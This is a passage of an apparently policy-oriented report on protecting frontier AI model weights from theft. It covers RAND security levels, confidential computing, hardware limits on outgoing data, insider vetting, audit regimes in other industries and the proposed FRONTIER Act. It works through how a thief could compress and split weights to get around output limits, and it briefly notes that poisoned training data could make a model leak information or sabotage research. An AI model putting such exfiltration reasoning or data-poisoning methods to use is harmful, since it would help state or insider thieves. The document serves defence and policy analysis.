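| Repeated test attacks | Any attacker the testers can imitate | SL3 | The real attacker has better methods |

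A company needs most of these together. At SL3, RAND tells it to assume that attackers already have access or abilities it didn't expect, and to have at least two independent layers of security. The minimum rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

If each layer of security stops nine attacks in ten and the layers fail independently, two layers let through one attack in a hundred, and four let through one in ten thousand. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with two layers and about 1% with four. These numbers are invented, and independence is hard to achieve. If one administrator can switch off all four layers, they give no more protection than a single layer against an attacker who recruits that administrator.

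### Fewer copies and fewer people who can take them

Reducing the number of copies of a model's weights is cheap and helps against almost all attackers. To do this, a company keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally managed machines, records every copy and deletes those it no longer needs. It can then concentrate its guards, alarms and monitoring on a few places.

The number of people who should have access to the weights is more controversial. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

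Better interfaces would remove much of this disagreement. Researchers testing a model usually need its answers, or measurements of what happens inside it, and not the file itself. They can send an experiment to a program that runs the model and returns only the results. Hundreds of people can then use the model while very few can copy it. RAND recommends keeping the program simple and using as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something else to try.

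The SL5 draft goes further and puts computers that can read the weights of the most sensitive models in a "Weight Enclave", where nobody may write and run code interactively. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it can run there. This would make it harder for an engineer to steal the weights with a few lines of code, but it would also slow down routine work such as fixing bugs.

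The draft requires two people for the most sensitive operations. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present in the rooms at all times. Entrances have interlocking doors and sensors to stop people from following a colleague in or lending out a badge, as Linwei Ding lent his to his intern.

### Encryption while the model runs

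Companies can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit fairly easily, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary system, a hacker who controls the chip's host computer may be able to read the decrypted weights from the chip's memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip first sends the AI company a signed record of its identity and the software it started with. If the record is correct, the AI company sends the encrypted weights, which the chip decrypts only inside its protected memory. The chip blocks the host from reading that memory and encrypts the data again before the host can access it. Someone with full control of the host, such as a rogue administrator at a cloud company, would see only encrypted data.

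RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as a next step in 2024, but considered the technology too immature for production use. It has improved since, but Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips still fall short of SL5. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor, and Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining several approved operations.

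The equipment must also work at a very large scale. Mitch and colleagues expected the largest data centres to have millions of AI chips within a few years, and nobody had run confidential computing at the scale that frontier training needs.

A related idea is to keep the weights in a tamper-resistant module that has no command for copying them out. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth and the secure module eighth among priorities in AI security.

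### A limit on outgoing data

The large size of a model's file gives defenders an unusual advantage. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send it out in about 4.4 hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take about five and a half years.

The limit has to be in hardware because a hacker who controls the network's software could lift a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the theft. It also only needs to delay the thief until rivals match the model. If they will do so within two years, a five-year delay is enough.

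Theft looks easier when the calculation uses more realistic assumptions. A thief may accept a slightly worse copy of the model and store each parameter in half a byte, which reduces the file to 500 gigabytes. If ten separate sites hold the weights and each has its own daily limit, the thief can take a different tenth of the file from each.

Legitimate traffic is the bigger problem. Suppose a popular service sends out 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text each. The limit on outgoing data then can't be lower than 400 gigabytes a day. A thief who hides data in a tenth of that allowance could take the compressed model in less than two weeks.

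| Situation | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Full file at one gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| Full file, limit of 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days |
| Compressed file, same limit | 500 days |
| Compressed file, ten sites with that limit each | 50 days |
| Compressed file, a tenth of a 400-gigabyte daily limit | 12.5 days |
| Somebody copies the file to a drive and carries it out | The limit has no effect |

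The first four transfer times assume that the thief can use the whole connection or allowance, which would probably attract attention because it would leave no room for normal work. Even so, the table may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful. A tight limit works well for a model that a company uses only for its own research but poorly for a popular chatbot.

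A company can tighten the limit by sending out less. Under the SL5 draft, for example, it could remove the model's working notes from each answer before it leaves the enclave, or let the model send out only a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside run it.

Physical theft needs separate protection, because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The SL5 draft requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which creates more drives that could be stolen. These drives are useless to a thief without the key, so the company should never let the same person carry both a drive and its key.

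### Isolated networks and trusted suppliers

For SL5, RAND recommends keeping weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for models that serve customers. The SL5 draft divides this isolated network into an outer area, where researchers can run experiments fairly freely, and enclaves inside it that hold the most sensitive weights. The outer area may connect several buildings, but each enclave must stay within one building.

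Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Electronics leak faint radio signals that a nearby spy could read, so the rooms need metal shielding and filtered power. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

Remote hackers would find an isolated network very hard to break into, but attackers can still reach it. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks among its 38 attack routes, and an attacker can also tamper with equipment before the company installs it. The draft requires companies to inspect important components for tampering, for example by X-raying them, and to hold their suppliers' own suppliers to the same rules.

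Training data needs checking too, since an attacker can hide instructions in it that later make a model leak information or sabotage research. Under the draft, new data stays in a separate area until software has checked it, and people review suspicious material. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such attacks by a capable adversary.

### Watching trusted people without treating them all as suspects

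Background checks help mostly against people who meant harm when they were hired. Monitoring, training and limits on access also help with employees who come under pressure later or are careless.

At SL3, RAND recommends a dedicated insider-threat programme, a way for staff to report concerns, and both automatic and manual checks on how people use the weights. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees and checks on investors, who could put pressure on the company. The security team must also be able to refuse other departments' requests for exceptions.

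The SL5 draft assigns every job to one of five tiers:

| | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Ordinary corporate access | Custodian of the weights |
| Checks before access | A detailed disclosure form and baseline checks | The same form, plus interviews with the person and their references |
| New checks | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks of criminal records and accounts | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
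| Other duties | A confidentiality agreement | Special handling rules and restrictions after leaving the job |

Employees in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth tier, they must also give notice of travel. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort.

These rules intrude a lot on people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the rules may also be hard to apply under state law. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much monitoring is feasible in California, which has strict rules on personal data and background checks, and in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data such as fingerprints. Many leading developers are headquartered in California.

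Foreign nationals are at a further disadvantage because an American company may be unable to check their records abroad as thoroughly. The draft leaves this problem unresolved as well. Excluding them all would be unfair and would harm AI research, which, as Mitch and colleagues note, relies heavily on foreign-born specialists. It would also not stop American citizens who steal because they need money or hold a grudge.

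It is better to apply the same rules to everyone with the same access, and to reduce how much the company has to trust any of them. An engineer who can't copy the weights single-handedly is less useful to a foreign intelligence service, whatever their nationality. Employees would also accept the programme more easily if restrictions were tied to roles, decisions could be appealed, and there were clear limits on what monitors may read. If they see it as a hunt for foreigners, they may stop reporting their own mistakes.

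### Test attacks that somebody could fail

A company can't know whether its protections work together until somebody tries to get past them. At SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite outside team with a large budget, access to designs and code, and permission to act like an insider. At SL4, it recommends that testers and automated software try to steal the model weights, and that at least some of the testers have experience with intelligence agencies.

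The tests must be repeated because a new chip, a hurried software update or a second data centre can open a new route.

The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the study. The authors disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendation still makes sense, because a vaguely specified test is easy to pass.

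### Cost and lead time

Reliable prices for SL4 and SL5 are hard to find, partly because companies have built so little of what those levels require. It is clearer how the requirements would slow work down. Under the SL5 draft, researchers would wait for code reviews and second approvals, work in rooms without wireless devices, and no longer be free to experiment directly on the weights. If a production system failed, engineers couldn't just plug in an outside device to find the fault.

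Training across distant data centres may be affected most badly. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training could work with a daily exchange of physical drives, but call this speculative. A company that had planned to train one model at several sites might need a single, much larger site instead.

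Other measures need years of notice:

- Chip makers must include the security features before they finalise a design. A company that asks afterwards has to wait for a later generation.
- Shielding, secure entrances and protected cables belong in the building plans. Adding them to a finished data centre would be expensive and sometimes impossible.
- A company has to recruit and vet custodians, train them, and build up a security team that understands state attackers.

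The task force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to do so in three years, or ideally less. Members of the task force are now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, an AI research training programme.

Under the task force's plan, a company could prepare the chips, buildings and staff in advance, then switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. This seems a sensible compromise, because the company pays early for what it can't buy quickly, but its researchers don't have to follow the most burdensome rules until the model justifies them. Six months is still a long time if the model that needs SL5 already exists, so the company would have to decide well before training ends.

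### Three things a company can't supply alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. For example, companies without government work can't normally get some of the best equipment, including the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for the most sensitive secrets and chips from the government's trusted suppliers. Mitch and colleagues examined three other kinds of help in more detail, drawing on interviews with experts from government, industry and cybersecurity.

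**Threat intelligence.** A company can see attempts to get into its own network but not a foreign agency's planning for the next one. One industry expert said that the government shares too many technical details that companies can find on their own, such as suspicious internet addresses, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Companies also have to deal with too many agencies.

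The main legal obstacle to sharing intelligence with companies is secrecy. Their staff need security clearances and special rooms to receive classified intelligence, and often can't tell colleagues what they learned. Agencies can avoid this problem by writing short unclassified warnings that hide their sources. Companies also worry about the legal risks of sharing information with the government. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to update a 2015 law that protects companies that do this, and to make clear that it covers AI developers and weaknesses specific to AI. The law was then due to expire in September 2025.

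More information isn't always better. A security team that receives a thousand warnings a day may overlook the one about its own engineer.

**Government test attacks.** Teams from the NSA, the armed forces and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA know how real state attackers operate, and some can use classified intelligence to imitate them. Their tests can also run longer. A CISA team spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. The government already offers free tests to defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and could extend them to AI developers.

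Developers might refuse, because the testers could see trade secrets or customer data that the company has a legal duty to protect. They may also fear that a bad result will attract a regulator's attention. A written agreement could limit what the testers may touch and who gets the results. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with an open exercise that the company's defenders can watch and learn from. The shortage of testers is harder to solve, since government teams were already in high demand when CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

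**Personnel vetting.** A company can call a former employer, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. The government could help in several ways:

| Option | Advantage | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full security clearance | Thorough checks and continuous monitoring | Only for US citizens, and the agency has a backlog |
| A tailored investigation without a clearance | Could include foreign nationals | Needs new legal powers and procedures |
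| A pass-or-fail check against government databases | Quick, and gives the company little private information | Mostly finds known threats, and can flag the wrong person |

The last option has a precedent in a former programme that checked chemical-plant workers against a terrorism watchlist. It found at least ten people with suspected links, but a spy with a clean record would pass such a check.

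Spies are so rare that almost any check for them will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company screens 5,000 people, two of whom are spies, with a check that catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and one or two spies. Anyone flagged should therefore get a closer look and a chance to respond, not automatic dismissal.

Employment law also limits how companies can vet applicants. In California, for instance, an employer can't ask about criminal history on an initial job application. Companies can still investigate later, but they need lawyers to plan the process, and they need clear rules on who may keep the results.

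Even with all three kinds of help, a company couldn't match a determined state. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage as the top priority. A government can threaten sanctions or retaliation, which a company can't do however much it improves its security.

### How far the leading developers have got

The leading developers don't state in their published policies which of RAND's security levels they have reached. Google DeepMind and Anthropic cite those levels only as recommendations, and Anthropic says it applies its own ASL-3 standard.

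Outsiders can't say much more. In its 2026 study of how to protect training methods and other secrets, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. This is an informed guess about similar protections, made without an inspection. The evidence is firmer for the top level, SL5. RAND considered it impossible in 2024, and the SL5 draft describes chips and buildings that companies still have to develop.

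Some of a company's security measures can be well ahead of the rest. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, which resembles part of SL5. But each of RAND's levels includes every control from the levels below, so a company with an isolated training cluster and weak checks on its own administrators would still fall short of SL3.

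## What other industries show about audits and penalties

Several other American industries have had security rules and outside checks for years, and their experience gives some idea of what audits and penalties can achieve.

Mitch and colleagues compared these regimes for RAND in 2025. They count seven in the text, but their first table lists eight. A later table has seven because it leaves out the federal programme for cloud services.

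| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Its hold over companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | The power grid | An industry body and a federal regulator | Penalties, since a 2005 law |
| Chemical plants | Dangerous chemicals | The cybersecurity agency CISA | A legal duty, which lapsed in 2023 |
| Nuclear power | Reactors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The licence to operate |
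| Classified contracting | State secrets | A defence security agency | Clearances and contracts |
| Defence contracting | Sensitive but unclassified data | The Defense Department | Contracts |
| Cloud services | Federal agencies' data | The General Services Administration | Permission to serve federal agencies |
| Health data | Patients' records | The health department | Fines and, in serious cases, prison |
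| Payment cards | Card details | An industry council | Banks' conditions for taking cards |

The researchers found too little public data on the companies' actual security to decide which regime protects best. They also held 17 interviews, but mainly to learn how the government could help AI developers, and few of the interviewees worked at AI labs. The evidence is therefore mostly about whether companies follow rules, with much less on whether doing so prevents theft.

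### Who can make companies comply

Electricity companies started with voluntary standards. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of an industry body, NERC. NERC couldn't force companies to follow its standards, and some didn't fully comply. It asked Congress for more authority, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

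The voluntary period for electric utilities lasted about forty years, even though they had a strong reason to want binding rules. They share a grid, so one careless company can cut off power to its neighbours' customers. AI developers are less exposed to one another's security failures, because a thief who breaks into one developer's network doesn't automatically get into the others'.

NERC still writes the standards, while the federal government approves and enforces them. This arrangement uses the industry's expertise, but it may keep the rules mild. A 2019 federal review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommends.

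The chemical-plant programme, by contrast, began with legal force and lost it in 2023, when its authority expired and CISA could no longer enforce the rules. The plants still pose a danger to the more than 89 million Americans who live or work within two miles of them. An end date gives lawmakers a reason to update a law, but the protection ends if they do nothing.

A regime also needs enough staff. The federal cloud programme was so slow to approve new services that some agencies used unapproved ones. A similar backlog in AI could delay a model's release or tempt officials to approve a developer's security without looking closely.

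### Detailed instructions or required results

Companies that handle classified information follow detailed rules. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that these rules are easier to understand and follow because they are unambiguous. They also leave less to argue about during an inspection, because an inspector can check, for example, whether a document is in a locked safe.

The chemical programme instead required plants to achieve 18 results, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each high-risk plant assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which officials reviewed. This suited sites that differed a lot. A fence may protect a remote plant, but a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building would do better to control access to that building than to fence off the campus.

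Detailed rules can lead to box-ticking, where a company completes the required steps and assumes it is secure. For example, an AI developer could encrypt every disk on its list without checking for copies of the weights elsewhere. Rules that require results instead of specific steps make that mistake less likely, but officials then have to judge whether a company's plan is good enough, and companies need the expertise to write one. Many small medical practices struggled to complete the risk assessments that health-data law requires.

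Outdated guidance was a problem even in the flexible chemical programme. By 2020 officials had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Advice on how to achieve a goal such as deterring theft goes out of date much faster than the goal itself.

Most regimes mix the two approaches. The payment-card standard gives detailed instructions but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective, much like the European code for AI. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a regime could prescribe access controls in detail and leave companies more freedom over insider threats, since workforces differ. That freedom would be risky for model weights, given that Anthropic left out the employees with the most access when it could define its own standard.

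### What auditors found after years of self-assessment

The health department's Office for Civil Rights oversees more than a million care providers, insurers and related companies under HIPAA, a 1996 law. In the early years it relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves, and rarely audited them unless there had been a complaint or a breach.

In 2016 and 2017 the HHS Office for Civil Rights audited 166 organisations, mostly doctors' practices, pharmacies and hospitals, and 41 of their suppliers. It picked them at random from pools meant to represent the industry, and checked 63 of the organisations and all the suppliers on security. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), only 14% of those 63 organisations and 17% of the suppliers had adequately analysed the risks to patients' data, and 94% of the organisations and 88% of the suppliers did too little to reduce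 those risks.

Thirteen of the 63 organisations gave no evidence of a serious attempt at a risk analysis. Auditors received irrelevant documents, including a sign-off page for a code of conduct. Some organisations thought buying a security product had fulfilled all their duties, and many had paid outside firms for a risk analysis that didn't meet the requirements.

The auditors only read documents, though, and gave organisations ten working days to send them. They could therefore pass a clinic that had an unprotected server, or fail a careful one because of poor paperwork. Of the 56 organisations and suppliers that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents.

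Of the 41 suppliers, 32 reported no breaches of patient data. They may have been right, but a company that has never looked for its weak points could easily miss a break-in.

Defence contractors had similar gaps. Since the 2010s, a standard contract clause has required them to use specified security measures to protect sensitive unclassified data. In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to check whether they complied. The inspector general published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

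The inspector general selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, without aiming for a statistically representative sample. Seventeen dropped out, for example because their contracts had expired or they didn't hold such data on their own networks. The auditors added a tenth company to the remaining nine to follow up an earlier audit. One of the ten used government equipment and appears in the report only because of a security incident, so the findings on security measures come from nine companies.

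| Weak or missing protection | Contractors, out of nine | What the same gap could mean for model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second proof of identity at login | 7 | A stolen password might be enough to reach them |
| Strong passwords | 7 | An attacker could guess one |
| Prompt repair of known flaws | 6 | A hacker could use a flaw that is already public |
| Protection of data on removable media | 6 | Somebody could carry out a copy on a drive |
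| Access limited to what each job requires | 3 | More employees could copy them |
| Records of system activity, and checks on them | 3 | Nobody might notice the theft |

The auditors' summary lists seven contractors with weak login checks, but their detailed findings describe all nine as falling short at least in part. One said a second login step was a financial hardship for a small business, and another thought its locked building made the step unnecessary. A third turned on the second step during the audit.

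The Defense Department was partly to blame. Its contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors met the requirements, and didn't always know which contractors held sensitive data. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and an email server for almost two years.

Nine companies are a small sample, but other audits support the result. The DoD Office of Inspector General carried out five audits of this kind between 2018 and 2023, according to JD Supra. In 2022 the office warned that weaknesses at existing contractors could go undetected because a new assessment rule didn't apply to those contractors. The weaknesses were common enough that the office published a special report on them, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

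The health and defence audits are good evidence that self-assessment leaves serious gaps, but weaker evidence that regular audits would close those gaps, because neither compared audited companies with similar unaudited ones. Auditors found poor risk analysis in health care in 2012, and the problem was still widespread four years later. A few audits in an industry of more than a million organisations probably give most of them little reason to change.

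### How defence moved to outside assessment and back

The Defense Department responded to its audits with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The revised version required many contractors to pass an assessment by an independent firm before they could win certain contracts. Implementation was largely on hold from 2022 until well into 2024 while officials finished the regulations, and the first phase began only in late 2025, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*.

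That phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The department planned to require outside assessments from 10 November 2026, but in July it suspended the requirement and set up a task force to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that on 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open calls for bids.

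Contractors still have to protect the data. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, says it will check compliance through self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. The task force outlined further steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

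The main reason for the suspension was cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of business are otherwise similar, dropping the outside assessor would save about a third of the cost, but it would also remove the part of the process that could reveal a false or mistaken self-assessment.

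The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a company's condition on only one day. She is right, but a self-assessment has the same limitation, so this is a better argument for more frequent checks or test attacks than for letting companies check themselves.

Small defense contractors told Congress that the government often marks too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to secure whole systems to protect a few files. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that, according to one contractor, the Pentagon's task force had also concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. AI developers should find marking easier, at least for weights, because they know which files to protect.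 Marking every document and conversation that reveals a valuable training method is much harder.

Many contractors kept working towards certification after the requirement was paused. In a survey by Redspin, 78% of respondents said they were continuing or already had certification, and 22% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin employs certified assessors, so it has an interest in this result, and contractors who value certification may have been more likely to answer. Large customers seem to have kept up some of the pressure. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23% of prime contractors, the companies that hire the others, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors.

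Having an outside assessor isn't enough if the assessor does poor work, as the payment-card scanners that certified an insecure shop showed.

### Fines, lost contracts and public naming

Most regimes punish companies only for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. A company that fails an audit usually gets a list of problems and a deadline to fix them. This makes companies more willing to cooperate, and it is enough when the problem is a missing policy document. When the problem exposes model weights, the length of the deadline matters a great deal, because a thief can exploit the weakness until the company fixes it, and the company can't undo a theft.

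Companies can be penalised over poor security even if nothing has been stolen. In November 2026 two related defence and aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that the companies lacked required protections and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security, but it did not allege a specific breach.

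Such cases make self-assessment more credible, because a company that lies about its security can lose far more than it would by admitting a weakness. But they are slow, and this settlement came almost nine years after the alleged false claims began in January 2018. The law also applies only when government payments are involved, so it wouldn't cover a false statement by an AI developer with no public money at stake.

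The more a company needs a contract or licence, the stronger the threat of losing it. A nuclear plant can't operate without its licence, but a company that handles classified information can give up that work if the rules become too burdensome. A frontier developer with many private customers could likewise give up federal contracts.

Naming companies publicly costs the government little. The health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a website often called the "wall of shame", and the nuclear regulator publishes its enforcement actions. A list of breaches would work badly for model theft, which the victim may never notice, because a company that monitors its network carefully would be more likely to appear on the list than one that doesn't. Publishing failed inspections would be fairer, as long as the company had time to fix the weakness before attackers could read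 about it.

All these penalties depend on somebody finding the violation. Between 2010 and 2023 the health department's investigative staff for HIPAA shrank by 30%, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. At one point the department had only 60 investigators, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. At the pace of the 2016 and 2017 audits, auditing every organisation once would take nearly ten thousand years. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found the audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

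No realistic fine could make up for such rare audits. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company saved about $209 million by protecting its weights too little. If a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an audit were the only threat, the fine would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter this. The health department also learns of possible violations from complaints and breach reports, but an intelligence service's theft of a model may produce neither.

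### How well the comparison fits AI

Inspecting frontier developers should be much easier than inspecting hospitals because there are so few of them. A regulator with 60 investigators could assign six to each of ten companies. The companies can also afford inspections. An assessment at the price that troubled small defence contractors would cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of one percent of the cash it had in June. Testing whether defences could stop a foreign intelligence service would cost far more than checking passwords, but the expense would still be small for a company of that size.

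An auditor with only ten possible clients would lose a large part of its market by losing one, so it has a reason not to upset any of them. Government inspectors who work closely with the same company for years may become too friendly with it, or hope to work there. A regulator could reduce these risks by assigning the auditors itself and rotating them.

The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. Seven years after the 2019 audit, the Defense Department still doesn't require the outside assessments that the audit helped to prompt. Downloadable AI models can catch up with a closely guarded one within months, as they did with Mythos Preview's hacking ability. If an AI regulator took ten years to revise its guidance, as the chemical programme did, the models it was protecting would no longer be worth stealing.

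Like AI developers, defence contractors and companies with classified work face attacks from foreign governments, so the security rules for them are better models for AI than the rules for health care or payment cards. But the public evidence from defence is mainly about basic protections. A developer could have strong passwords, prompt software fixes and encrypted drives and still lose its weights to a state service with a hundred specialists, so an audit of such protections would have to come with realistic test attacks.

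AI security also lacks the obvious failures that led to stricter rules elsewhere. When the grid failed in 1965 and 2003, millions of people noticed at once, and Congress eventually acted. A quiet theft of model weights may never put that kind of pressure on lawmakers. The chemical and nuclear regimes are more relevant because officials created them to prevent disasters, without waiting for one to happen.

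## Designs for binding rules and the objections to them

After comparing these industries, Mitch and colleagues sketched three security regimes for American AI developers. The government could order developers to protect their models, it could buy only from developers that do, or the industry could certify its own members.

### RAND's three designs

The strictest design needs an act of Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would oversee every developer whose general-purpose model passes a threshold for high risk. The developer would register the model and assess its own security, and the institute would assign a tier based on risk. The developer would then submit a security plan, which officials would review and approve before inspecting the site. After that, the developer would undergo regular audits, submit a risk report every quarter and face break-in attempts by government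 testers. The requirements include protection against attacks by foreign states, which the European code requires only if a company expects such attacks.

A company that doesn't meet the requirements first gets a plan for fixing the problem, then rising penalties, and finally an order to suspend operations. Suspension is a much bigger threat than most fines. In the earlier hypothetical example, weak security saved a company about $209 million. If that company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and keeps 20% of it, it would lose more than it saved in eight days without sales.

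The second design extends FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, to AI. A developer that wants federal customers works out which of three impact levels applies, writes a security plan, passes an outside assessment and gets an authorisation that it must renew. The government can suspend or revoke the authorisation but can't impose fines. The level depends partly on how sensitive the government's data is, so the design is poorly suited to preventing theft. A model that drafts routine letters for a federal agency might get the lowest level, even if the theft of its weights would be very dangerous.

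In the third design, an industry consortium writes the standard. A developer registers its model, an outside auditor examines the company, and a committee decides whether to list it in a public register. The worst penalty is removal from the register. The payment-card industry has a similar system, but banks can refuse to deal with a shop that doesn't comply. The AI industry would need companies with similar power, perhaps cloud companies or insurers.

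| | Who runs it | Worst penalty | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government standards | New federal institute | Suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | General Services Administration | Loss of federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Industry consortium | Public removal from the register | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
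| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements about designs that nobody has tried. They follow from how many developers each design covers and how much a developer loses by ignoring it. The order is probably right, but the top rating for compliance assumes a regulator with enough inspectors. Health-data law also has full legal force, yet most of the organisations audited under it did too little about risks to patients' data.

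### The FRONTIER Act

The bill closest to the first design is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies its main duties to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The revenue threshold is far below the $500 million a year in the state laws, so fewer start-ups would be exempt, though a laboratory with rich investors and no sales still would be.

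Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the protection of "nonpublic model weights", and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. These duties resemble those in the Illinois law, but the bill also directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them yearly. An ambitious Under Secretary could use this power to make every company name the attackers it plans to stop, including its own staff. It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could also demand a minimum level of protection, because the bill requires information on "how" a developer secures its weights, and a company could argue that the minimum requirements apply only to the framework document.

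The bill's rule on incidents is much better than those in the state laws. It counts theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident whether or not anybody gets hurt. In the earlier case of the employee who copied the weights, the company would have to report the theft.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years face a further check. A private verifier with a government licence must assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The level is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The verifier at least has to judge substance, but this is a strange test for security. In the earlier invented example, a company that considered only its own losses left society with an expected loss of about $1.4 billion. If its model brought $50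 billion of benefits, the company would pass, even though spending another $306 million on protection would have cut society's expected loss by $967 million. A better test would be whether more protection is worth its cost.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The power to suspend models is of limited use against theft, because a badly protected model may not appear to pose an imminent risk until someone has stolen it, and suspending it then would be too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

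Another weakness is that the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

By December the bill hadn't reached the House floor. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

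The proposals differ on state laws. The introduced version would bar states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but she has yet to publish bill text. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft that preceded the bill to be the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state laws. Federal pre-emption would weaken protection against theft only slightly, since the state laws require so little.

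### Other proposals, and who wants them

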